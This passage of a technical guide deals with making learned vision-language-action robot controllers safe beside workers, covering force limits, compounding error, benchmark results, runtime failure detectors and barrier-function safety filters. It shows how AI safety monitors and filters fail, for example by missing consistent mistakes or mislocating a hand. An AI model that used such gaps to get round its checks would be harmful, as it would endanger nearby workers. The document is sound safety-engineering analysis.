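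The arm presses with 178 newtons at that stiffness and displacement, more than the limit for a clamped hand, even though every check has passed. Because passivity doesn't limit force, Cao and colleagues added a separate monitor that reads the force sensor at the wrist. The monitor slows the arm to 40% of its speed when the sideways force reaches 15 newtons and stops it at 25 newtons.

Of 1,000 deliberately bad proposals, 50.5% violated the passivity condition without the software's correction, and none did with it. According to a mathematical proof, correction should make any proposal meet this condition, as long as the arm's displacement and speed stay within assumed limits. The proof doesn't cover force, and in a simulation that ran random proposals through the same software, only 79% of trials stayed within the force and passivity limits.

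The network's proposals helped with the task. With them, a real AUBO-i5 arm inserted a connector in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 with the same kind of protective software but no information from the VLA, and 18 of 30 with a conventional energy-based controller. No attempt exceeded the force thresholds. With the plug of an electric car charger, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts, while π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence that commands motion directly, succeeded in 4. In simulation, adding the safety correction to π0.5 raised the share of trials within the limits from 87.5% to 95.8% and left its success rate at 26%. A factory could therefore benefit from the conventional layer even if its network never proposes a stiffness.

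### Using learned yielding at the bench

Unlike a fixed spring, a trained network can make a robot firm while it pushes a part into a fixture and soft while it reaches past someone's arm. But training makes the robot soft only on average, and the tests cover only a few situations. Under a steady load, He and Nakamura's robot was twice as stiff as its setting. A network might also respond differently to a push when the robot is in a posture, or holding a part, that its training didn't include. An engineer calculating the worst case therefore shouldn't count on the network to yield.

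In the running case, the engineer could let the network choose both the targets and the stiffness, while the impedance controller caps the stiffness at 1,000 N/m and keeps the target within 5 cm of the gripper. The network could then make the arm softer than the cap but not stiffer, and it couldn't raise the sustained push at the gripper above 50 newtons by moving its targets. This removes the danger described by the formula for effective stiffness, but the speed limit near the bench is still needed to limit the first impact.

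Two pushing tests would show how the network affects the arm's stiffness. In the first, the engineer freezes the targets and pushes the gripper with a force gauge to measure the stiffness of the controller and arm alone. In the second, the network runs normally, and the engineer pushes for at least a second to give the network time to respond. If the arm is stiffer in the second test, the network is adding resistance. Retraining the network can change only the second result.

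The 50-newton figure applies only at the gripper. At a joint 0.8 m away, that force corresponds to a torque of 40 newton-metres. With the same torque, the arm would press with 160 newtons on a hand trapped 0.25 m from the joint. A force sensor at the wrist, like the one on the PaCo-VLA arm, wouldn't detect this contact. The engineer would have to limit the torque at that joint to 35 newton-metres to stay within 140 newtons, or arrange the bench so that nobody can reach that part of the arm.

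## Testing how predictable a learned controller is

Limits on speed, stiffness and torque determine how hard the arm in the running case can press on a hand, but the engineer can't use them to predict where the arm will go or whether it will reach for the hand. "Predictable", a word people often apply to programmed arms but not to neural networks, has at least three meanings, and the two compare differently under each.

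### Three meanings of "predictable"

A controller is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. The arm's path is known in advance if an engineer can see the motion before the arm makes it. The controller's behaviour is foreseeable if an engineer can tell what it will do in a situation nobody has tried.

| | Programmed arm | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable** | Yes, usually to within a fraction of a millimetre | Yes, if the weights, random numbers and inputs are identical, but two camera images never quite are |
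| **Path known in advance** | Yes, apart from camera corrections that follow a written rule | Only about a second ahead |
| **Foreseeable in a new situation** | Mostly, because it ignores any change that its sensors and rules don't cover | Only as far as tests in similar situations show |

The programmed arm does better in every row, but being foreseeable doesn't make it safe for a hand left in its path.

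A network with fixed weights is a long calculation that doesn't change during a shift. π0.7 starts each action chunk from random numbers, so identical images can lead to different motions, but a developer can fix those numbers to make the calculation repeat exactly. This helps an engineer reproduce a fault from a log. It is less useful for predicting the next pick, because the light, camera noise and part positions will have changed a little, and a small change can have a large effect. For example, a network that has learned two routes round an obstacle may produce one route for one image and the other for another image that looks the same to a person.

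### How small errors grow

Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in training and those in use. It can come from outside the network, as when someone knocks the camera, the factory buys new gloves, or the evening sun reaches the bench. The network can also cause it. A slightly wrong command moves the arm to a position that no demonstration included, where the next command is more likely to be wrong, and the arm drifts further from the demonstrated positions. Researchers call this compounding error.

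Suppose a pick takes 10 seconds and the network starts a new chunk 2.5 times a second, which makes 25 chunks. If each chunk has a 0.2% chance of containing a mistake, and one mistake ruins the pick, the success rate is:

0.998²⁵ = 95.1%

At one pick every 10 seconds, the arm would fail about 140 times in an eight-hour shift.

The calculation treats mistakes as independent. In the worst case, one mistake puts the arm in a situation so unlike its training data that every later chunk in that pick is wrong too. The table gives the expected number of wrong chunks in both cases.

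| Length of task | Arm recovers after each mistake | Every chunk after a mistake is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 chunks | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 50 chunks | 0.10 | 2.5 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the number of wrong chunks if the arm recovers, but almost quadruples it if the errors compound. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total penalty for imitation errors can grow with the square of a task's length.

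Errors can also shrink from one chunk to the next. If the gripper starts 2 mm off and each chunk makes the error 10% larger, it is 22 mm off after 25 chunks. If each chunk instead removes 10% of the error, it ends up 0.14 mm off. Developers can make this correction more likely by recording demonstrations in which the operator recovers from a bad position. A taught path needs no such training, because each stored point is an absolute position and an error at one point doesn't carry over to the next.

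Safety software can also put a network in unfamiliar situations. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a safety layer that steers an arm around obstacles. The detour sometimes left the arm higher than it was in most of the training data, and the network could then behave erratically and fail to finish the task.

### Moving the camera, the lights and the objects

Most tests of distribution shift use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, or LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scene. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released models on both, with three random seeds per test. The table gives the success rates of the four VLAs among them.

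| Model | Standard scene | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Objects rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 70.6% | 96.8% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 94.9% | 74.9% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 57.0% | 93.7% | 79.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 40.2% | 94.5% | 75.9% |

Wang and colleagues consider only the first two rows strictly comparable, because they had not fully confirmed the other two set-ups. Even so, a model's score in the standard scene is almost no guide to how well it works when the camera is moved. The model with the highest standard score did worst with the camera moved, so a buyer who compared only standard scores would have chosen it.

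A programmed arm that uses a camera to find parts also fails if the camera moves. If the camera hangs 1 m above the bin and someone knocks it 5 degrees to one side, the arm misses by about 9 cm. An engineer can calculate this error and detect it with a fixed marker in the bin, but has no similar way to calculate where a VLA will send the gripper.

Models have become less sensitive to camera position. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites earlier LIBERO-Plus results in which success fell from over 90% to below 30%. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), developers recorded demonstrations from five camera positions and then ran their model on a real robot with a hand-held camera. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) reports 94.4% success with a moved camera and 95.8% across all the LIBERO-Plus changes. That system uses its own images to locate each object and a demonstration video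 only to see how to do each step. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 120 trials, but the method looks promising for a workstation where cameras get knocked.

The strength of a disturbance matters as much as its type. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs in 93,800 simulated trials, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The models' success rates were 79 to 97% without disturbance and 40 to 63% with it. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to an average of 33% of the normal rate, compared with 48% for delayed commands and 78% for an irrelevant extra object. At the bench, a worker's arm could block the camera's view many times a day.

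In the same tests, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths. An engineer who tried only mild blur would have rated the two about equally. Lighting tests can mislead in the same way. Changes in lighting made little difference in the table above, but *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a success rate of only 53.5% for its own model under extreme lighting. In one failure in dim light, the robot knocked a bowl down beside the plate.

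A network may also move less predictably while still completing its task. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) looked only at successful runs. On one set of LIBERO tasks, moving the camera lowered π0.5's success rate from 98.8% to 69.7%. The runs that still succeeded typically took 22.5% longer, and their average jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) rose by 24%. Their duration also varied more than twice as much from run to run. In one successful run, the robot dropped a bowl and picked it up again. A metal part dropped this way could injure a hand on the bench.

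VLANeXt, another VLA, had almost the same success rate with the moved camera, 68.0%, but its successful runs took only 4% longer and were hardly jerkier. Someone working beside the arm would find it easier to get used to than the other model. The engineer in the running case should therefore record the gripper's path, speed and dropped parts in every test, and repeat the tests with the camera turned, the view partly blocked and the parts rearranged. All the figures from Higham and colleagues come from simulation, so they can guide what to measure on the real arm but can't replace those measurements.

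### Why a success rate is not a safety rate

Factory results are starting to appear. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest VLA on 10 November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running this model and a second model that tracked the workflow picked metal brackets out of bulk bins on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many picks the robot attempted or how long the trial lasted.

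This is impressive for a task so close to the running case. At one pick every 10 seconds, a 96% success rate would still mean about 115 failures in an eight-hour shift, and a person might have to reach in after any of them. But the figure doesn't measure safety. Putting a bracket in the wrong container counts as a failure even though it hurts nobody, and a pick that ends correctly may count as a success even if the robot hit someone's arm on the way.

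Hu and colleagues measured task completion and collision avoidance separately. They placed everyday objects near the target or in the arm's path in 1,600 simulated episodes and let each episode continue after a collision. π0.5 completed 57.8% of the tasks, but only 17.1% of the episodes were free of collisions, so in at least 40.7% of episodes it completed the task but had a collision. The original LIBERO tasks rarely put anything in the arm's way, so the model had little opportunity to learn avoidance from them.

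In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models that did have that opportunity. They generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations in simulation and trained eight VLAs on them. A trial ended as a failure as soon as the robot broke a safety rule. In one group of tasks, the arm had to move around a simulated human hand holding an object. When the objects and hand postures were new to the model, π0.5, the best of the eight overall, succeeded in 51.3% of trials, collided in 10.0% and failed without a collision in the other 38.7%. Across the benchmark, failures without a collision often occurred because the robot hesitated until time ran out, got stuck in an awkward posture or reached for the wrong object.

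Training on 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50 reduced π0.5's collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0%. Cui and colleagues conclude that more data improves safety, but each rate comes from only 150 trials (five tasks, ten trials per task, three random seeds). The difference is about four collisions, which could easily be chance.

Their tests on a cluttered table show more clearly how a success rate can miss a rise in collisions. Rearranging the objects lowered π0.5's success rate only slightly, from 58.0% to 56.3%, but raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%. Engineers therefore need to count unwanted contacts and near misses separately, and showing that their rate is low enough for a workplace takes far more trials than any of these benchmarks included.

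### Can a model tell when the robot is about to hit someone?

A factory might add a second model to watch the cameras and stop the arm before a collision. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduces a test of this called TouchSafeBench. The test contains 2,940 simulated episodes of a mobile robot with an arm sharing rooms with a person, and its correct answers come from the simulator's record of contacts. In the first task, a model receives images from three moments and must decide whether the robot is safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the second, it must warn of a collision before it happens. For collisions with a person, the last image came between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds before contact.

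The main score is Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers. Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with the share of real cases it found. Random guessing would score about 33%. The best result for recognising a current collision was 56.2%, from GPT-5.5 with four camera views. The best for early warning was 51.2%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A human expert who saw the four-view clips scored 74% for recognising collisions and 75% for early warning.

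False alarms would be a particular problem at the bench. When the robot passed close to the person without touching them, GPT-5.5 with four views raised an alarm in 74% of cases, compared with 22% for the expert. At GPT-5.5's rate, an arm that puts a part down near someone's hands every 10 seconds would stop about 2,100 times a shift. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model trained for robotics, raised far fewer false alarms but was no better at recognising collisions overall.

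The problem doesn't seem to come from the simulated images. When GPT-5.5 had to classify real recordings of a robot among people as "safe" or "near-collision", it was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those recordings contained no actual contact. The three models are also older than today's strongest, and they had only still images and a written description of the robot's body. The results are a reason not to rely on a general-purpose model as a safety monitor, but they don't show that a purpose-built hand detector would do as badly.

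The best evidence for learned perception comes from LIBERO-Safety. When the simulated hand moved, π0.5 completed 58.7% of trials without breaking a safety rule. A programmed arm whose path crossed the hand's position would have hit it every time unless a separate sensor stopped it. Cui and colleagues also removed every obstacle from a table where the training demonstrations had always included some. π0.5 took the arm straight to the target instead of repeating the demonstrated detours, so it was evidently responding to what was on the table. It had trained on thousands of demonstrations from the same simulator, which may explain why it did better than the models in TouchSafeBench, which had only a prompt.

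A conventional motion planner did better still when the simulator gave it exact positions, including the hand's. In the tests with unfamiliar objects and hand postures, it succeeded in 87% of trials and never collided. The learned controller's advantage is therefore mainly over programs that can't detect the hand. It may be safer to use a network only to find the hand and let conventional software plan the path. Hu and colleagues' safety layer works partly in this way, using learned models to identify and locate obstacles. It raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9%, and most of the remaining collisions came from misidentified or badly located obstacles. None of these figures comes from a test with a real person, who might reach towards the gripper just as it arrives.

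### Detecting a failure as it happens

A runtime failure detector monitors the network during the task and stops the arm, or calls for help, when something looks wrong. It can check whether the current images differ too much from the training data. It can also have the network generate several chunks from the same images, using different random numbers, and check whether they agree.

Another signal is whether overlapping chunks agree. π0.7 switches to a new chunk before finishing the old one, so the unused steps of the old chunk cover the same moments as the start of the new one. If the old chunk leads to the bench and the new one to the wall of the bin, the network has changed course abruptly. In 2024, Agia, Sinha and colleagues built Sentinel, a detector that combines this kind of consistency check with a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is making progress.

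The engineer still has to choose how much disagreement triggers a stop. One common method, conformal prediction, sets the threshold from successful runs:

1. Run the task successfully 99 times and record the highest disagreement score in each run.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 95th score as the threshold.

A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, if it comes from the same conditions as the 99 runs. At 2,880 picks a shift, this allows up to 144 false alarms. Reducing them to about one a shift would take almost 2,900 successful runs, with the threshold set at their highest score.

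The guarantee covers only false alarms, not the share of real failures the detector catches, and it no longer holds if someone moves the camera. A detector based on disagreement also misses consistent mistakes. If the network mistakes a gloved hand for a part, every chunk may direct the arm smoothly to the hand, leaving no disagreement to detect.

The check also takes time. The network starts a new chunk every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and at 0.13 m/s the gripper moves 4 to 6.5 cm between chunks. In the last 10 cm above the bench, the detector might make only one or two comparisons before contact. The detector could prevent many ruined picks, but the engineer shouldn't count on it to protect a person's hand.

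### What a formal proof can cover

Tests sample some of the situations a network may meet. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range. For example, suppose a very small network receives the distance d from the gripper to a hand, in metres, and outputs a speed in metres per second:

speed = 0.10 + 0.5 × max(0, d − 0.08)

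For any distance from 0 to 0.10 m, the "max" term lies between 0 and 0.02, so the speed lies between 0.10 and 0.11 m/s. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs and proves that the network never exceeds 0.13 m/s within 10 cm of the hand. But the proof assumes that d is correct. If the camera software reports that a hand 5 cm away is at 50 cm, the network outputs 0.31 m/s without contradicting the proof.

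Real networks contain many such "max" terms. Each can be on or off, so each one doubles the number of combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. They still verified properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 "max" units. It had about 13,000 parameters in total, compared with about 5 billion in π0.7.

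Later tools can handle image networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove something much narrower, such as that the output doesn't change if every pixel of one particular image becomes slightly lighter or darker. Turning the camera by a few degrees can change many pixels greatly, so such a proof wouldn't cover the camera changes that reduced performance so much in the LIBERO-Plus tests.

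Defining what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than the network's size. To prove that an arm never reaches for a hand, an engineer would need a mathematical definition of every image that contains a hand, including hands in gloves, in shadow or half-hidden by a part, and no range of pixel values captures that. A proof about a single chunk would also do little to show that a whole pick is safe, because each motion changes the next image. The engineer would have to model the arm, the cameras and the person as well, and the proof would be only as good as those models. It is much easier to prove that a few lines of ordinary code keep the arm below a set speed near the bench, because the code's inputs are measured joint angles and speeds instead of images.

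## Limiting a learned controller with an independent safety system

A common proposal for making a learned controller safe is to let the network choose the motion and have a simpler system limit the arm's speed, force and reach or stop the arm. Engineers verify the simpler system separately, so they can retrain the network without verifying the limits again.

A safety system for a learned controller usually has two layers. A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the servo and alters any that would lead to an unsafe state. Beneath the filter, safety functions measure what the arm actually does and stop it if it exceeds a limit. The filter may have a bug or receive bad data, so the safety functions must work without it, using their own sensors, processor and switch for the motor power. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this kind of arrangement on Digit, the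 company's humanoid. A safety PLC, a dedicated industrial computer, takes over if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

Even a simple speed limit has to account for the monitor's reaction time and the arm's braking distance. In the running example, the arm may move at no more than 0.13 m/s in the last 10 cm above the bench. If the network fails to slow down and the arm enters this zone at 1 m/s, a monitor that takes 0.1 seconds to react is too late, because the arm has already covered the 10 cm and hit the bench at 1 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² would take another 12.5 cm. The monitor therefore has to enforce a limit that starts about 33 cm above the bench and falls gradually to 0.13 m/s at 10 cm.

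### Keeping a protective distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the arm stops before the person can reach it. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain that observer systems outside the robot provide this function. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a test protocol, cites ISO's term for the shortest permissible distance, the protective separation distance. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

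S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table shows the calculation for the running case at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.25 seconds. The last three values are assumptions about the sensor and the arm.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person moves while the arm reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.35 s = 0.56 m |
| Sr | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
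| Ss | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.125 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Zr | Error in the arm's measured position | 0.01 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | 0.945 m |

The person's speed comes from another standard, ISO 13855. According to Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), the standard assumes 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm, and allows 1.6 m/s to be used when the calculated distance is more than 0.5 m.

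The bin is 1 m from the bench, so if a hand is on the bench, the robot arm has to start braking about 5 cm after it leaves the bin. If the robot slows to 0.13 m/s, the required separation is still 0.44 m, using the higher speed for a person's reaching arm. Most of that distance comes from the person's movement. Speed and separation monitoring is therefore better suited to protecting a colleague who walks past than the person at the bench.

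If better brakes could slow the arm at 8 m/s², the distance at 1 m/s would fall from 0.95 to 0.68 m. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* argues that robot manufacturers should improve their arms' stopping performance and publish more data on it. It also notes that the arm can restart automatically once the person has moved away.

A learned controller can increase the required safety distance. The 2024 version of ISO 13855 accounts for the possibility that a machine may speed up before its brakes respond. If the network accelerates the arm at 4 m/s² during the reaction time, the arm is moving at 1.4 m/s when braking starts, and the distance grows to about 1.25 m. Because the engineer can't check the path in advance, they have to assume the worst acceleration everywhere, unless a safety function prevents the arm from exceeding 1 m/s.

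### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A control barrier function lets a filter slow the arm gradually instead of stopping it. The function, usually written h, is positive when the robot is in a safe state and zero at the boundary. For a gripper moving straight towards a person who is standing still, h can be the distance d to the person minus a margin m:

h = d − m

The arm is safe as long as h never falls below zero. The filter ensures this by limiting how fast h may shrink:

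rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Here γ is a gain that the engineer chooses. If the gripper approaches at speed v, then h shrinks at exactly that speed, so the condition becomes:

v ≤ γ(d − m)

If the gripper is 0.5 m from the person, the margin is 0.2 m and the gain is 2 per second, the filter lets the gripper approach at up to 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 m/s. It reduces a network command of 1 m/s to 0.6 m/s and leaves a command of 0.4 m/s unchanged. If the gripper always moves as fast as the filter allows, its distance from the margin shrinks from 30 cm to 11 cm after half a second and 4 cm after one second, and it keeps getting closer without ever crossing the margin.

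In three dimensions, the filter finds the velocity closest to the network's command that still meets the condition. Suppose the network commands 1 m/s at 45 degrees to the line between the gripper and the person. The gripper would approach the person at 0.71 m/s and move sideways at 0.71 m/s. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A computer can solve this small optimisation problem, known as a quadratic program, in a few milliseconds or less.

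The gain γ has to suit how hard the arm can brake. An arm that follows the limit has to decelerate at γ times its speed, which is 2 m/s² at 1 m/s with a gain of 2. With a gain of 10, it may keep moving at 1 m/s until it is 10 cm from the margin, and then has to brake at 10 m/s². An arm that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs 12.5 cm to stop, so it crosses the margin despite the mathematical guarantee that it won't.

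If the person also moves towards the arm at speed w, the limit becomes γ(d − m) − w. A hand approaching at 0.5 m/s lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1 m/s. If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the limit is −1 m/s, so the arm must back away at 1 m/s. The protective-distance formula is stricter than the limit for a stationary person because it assumes that the person could start moving at any time. At a distance of 0.5 m, under the same assumptions as before, it allows only about 0.22 m/s, so a filter that treats the person as stationary doesn't satisfy it.

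### Filters for vision-language-action models

In December 2025, Hu and colleagues combined a control barrier function with a VLA. Their filter, AEGIS, is the safety layer that raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% in simulation. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at one camera image and names the single obstacle most likely to be in the way.
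2. A second network, Grounding DINO, finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface.
3. The software discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.
4. A control barrier function keeps this ellipsoid apart from another one around the gripper, correcting the VLA's commands 20 times a second.

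The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds per command and requires no retraining. On the simulated benchmark SafeLIBERO, π0.5 completed 67.5% of the tasks with the filter and 57.8% without it. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides the object the arm is supposed to pick up. But on the longest tasks, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter. They also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm, but their paper gives no counts and refers readers to a video for the results.

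AEGIS protects only the gripper and doesn't update the obstacle's position. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the protection to the whole arm and to moving obstacles. Its software divides the workspace into small cells, uses depth sensors to mark the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation for the free space. The solution is zero on every surface and rises smoothly away from it, like a sheet pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up from below, so it can serve as h for obstacles of any shape. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and on any object the gripper is holding.

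A map with 1 cm cells throughout the workspace would take 262 milliseconds to update. Using 3 cm cells for most of the space and 1 cm cells only around the task reduced the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

Wilkinson and colleagues tested their method and AEGIS on SafeLIBERO under the same rules, giving AEGIS the correct name of each obstacle. They changed how the benchmark counts collisions and successes, so their figures differ from the original ones.

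| Controller | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, and the two completed about the same number of tasks safely. Without the points on the held object, VLPSA's share of collision-free episodes fell to 76.7%. Those points matter in the running example because the part may stick out further than the gripper.

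The team then ran the filter on a real Franka FR3 with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. They trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none of which contained an obstacle. The network produced a new chunk of actions 10 times a second, the software updated the map 40 times a second and the filter ran 150 times a second. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The arm avoided both, resumed work whenever the space cleared and completed the task twice. This is good evidence that such a filter can keep up with a real person, but the paper gives no collision rate for the real arm.

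*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the movement of one named hazard in the camera image. On a small SO-101 arm, with a bottle or box in the way, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the filter had no effect. The arm completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

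All three filters greatly reduce collisions, but touching the hazard in 3 of 16 runs would be unacceptable if the hazard were a hand. Agarwal ran the filter on a laptop, and Wilkinson and colleagues timed theirs on an ordinary graphics card. Neither study shows that its filter is reliable enough to be a safety function, so a factory would still need separate speed and force limits beneath it.

### When the filter has the wrong picture

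A filter can protect a hand only if the hand is located correctly. AEGIS may select a carton as the main obstacle and leave out the hand beside it. Even if it selects the hand, the 20% of points it discards could include the fingertips. In Agarwal's simulations, the model mislabeled the hazard in 6 of 624 episodes, so the filter protected a different object. This error wasn't visible in the overall collision rate.

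Wilkinson and colleagues treat everything in the map as an obstacle, so their software doesn't have to identify obstacles. To let the arm pick up a part and put it down, the software clears the map around the part and the place where it will go. At the bench, this could erase the hand from the map just where the arm is about to put the part. The engineer would need a separate hand detector that can add the hand back to the map.

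The guarantee also depends on how well the mathematical model describes the arm. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the gripper starts in a safe position and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Wilkinson and colleagues assume that the arm closely follows the velocities the filter commands, which is harder for an arm with 30 kg of moving mass than for a light one. Agarwal lists more assumptions, including that the hazard doesn't move, and so describes the drop in collisions as an experimental result.

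Sometimes no command meets every condition, for example when a hand approaches faster than the arm can retreat. Agarwal's software then carries out the network's original command and records the event, while the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's design is unsuitable for work near people because it removes the protection in the most difficult situations. A stop is usually better, though it can leave a hand trapped.

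### Stops, detours and necessary contact

A cautious filter can keep an arm safe but also prevent it from finishing its task. In Agarwal's simulations with stationary hazards, π0.5 avoided the hazard but failed the task in 1.5% of episodes without the filter and in 21.9% when the filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm. At one pick every 10 seconds, the higher rate would leave about 630 picks unfinished in an eight-hour shift. Every simulated scene contained an obstacle, as the bench does when someone is working there.

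Many failures happen because the filter and the network aren't coordinated. Wilkinson and colleagues describe cases in which the VLA kept directing the arm to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In others, the arm needed to take a long detour, but the network kept commanding it to move in the blocked direction. Agarwal points out that the network doesn't take the filter's corrections into account until it computes its next chunk. If its targets keep advancing while the filter holds the arm back from a person's hand, the arm could lunge forward when the hand moves away. The filter should therefore hold back the targets too, or discard the rest of the chunk after a stop.

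A keep-out distance rules out work that requires contact or near-contact. Agarwal excludes tasks in which the robot has to touch the hazard. In the running example, a 20 cm margin around the worker's hand would prevent the gripper from delivering a part beside the hand. Even with no margin, the speed limit would approach zero near the hand, so the arm would never quite reach it.

The engineer can solve this by letting the arm continue at a low speed instead of stopping. Near the hand, the filter would limit the arm to 0.13 m/s, the speed calculated earlier for a clamped hand. Farther away, the barrier function would set the limit. If the hand stays still where the part should go, the 1 m move takes about 3.5 seconds with a gain of 2 and a margin of 20 cm. With a gain of 4 and a margin of 5 cm, it takes about 2 seconds, but the arm has to brake at its full 4 m/s². If the filter misses the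 hand, the monitored speed limit above the bench and the force limit still apply.

### Whether AI should be allowed to detect people

The traditional view is that a safety function should contain no AI. Michael Bearman takes this position in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), though he accepts that AI can make warehouses more productive. A conventional laser scanner measures how long light takes to return from a surface, whether that surface is a bare hand or a gloved one. Engineers can list the ways the scanner may fail and test for them. A neural network, however, can miss a person even when every component is working. If a safety system that uses a neural network shares cameras with the VLA, glare could cause the VLA to steer towards a hand and the safety system to miss it at the same time.

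The argument for using AI in the safety system is that simple sensors can't distinguish people from objects. NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for robot safety, gives the example of an autonomous forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own sensors treat the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so it slows sharply or stops. NVIDIA's system uses cameras mounted around the loading area and a neural network that detects people. It switches off the forklift's own protective sensors when the forklift is inside the trailer and no one is in the loading area, and switches them back on when a worker enters.

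NVIDIA's design pairs the network with a separate monitor that checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, for instance because the lights have dimmed. If the monitor finds a problem, the forklift's own sensors come back on. The software that decides whether to stop the forklift runs on a part of the chip physically isolated from the AI. According to NVIDIA, the testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept. But the monitor can catch only conditions it detects as unusual, and the network might also miss a person in an ordinary image.

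Separating the two uses of AI makes the disagreement easier to resolve. A network that can only slow or stop the robot leaves the conventional protection intact if it misses a person, and its false alarms only waste time. Letting a network switch off a sensor or raise a speed limit, as in the forklift example, requires far stronger evidence because a missed person can then lead to an injury.

At the bench, a hand detector could safely make the arm slow down earlier or wait until a hand has moved. Using it to lift the 0.13 m/s limit whenever the bench looks empty would shorten the 1 m move from about 1.9 to 1.25 seconds. But if the detector then missed a hand, the arm could hit it at 1 m/s with a force of about 1,060 newtons, more than seven times the limit for clamping. The time saved hardly justifies that risk unless the detector meets the requirements for a safety function.

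### Stopping an arm

Every protection described so far may end in a stop, and there are three kinds. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2021) give definitions of two of them from ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine comes to rest, then removes it. Machinery standards also define a category 2 stop, which keeps the motors powered to hold the machine still, but it isn't suitable as an emergency stop.

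For an arm bolted to the floor, a category 0 stop is simple and reliable because brakes in the joints hold the arm once the power is off, without relying on the controller. A category 1 stop needs a working controller, which can brake the arm smoothly and keep it on its path. In case the controller fails, the safety system can cut the power after a fixed time, whether or not the arm has stopped.

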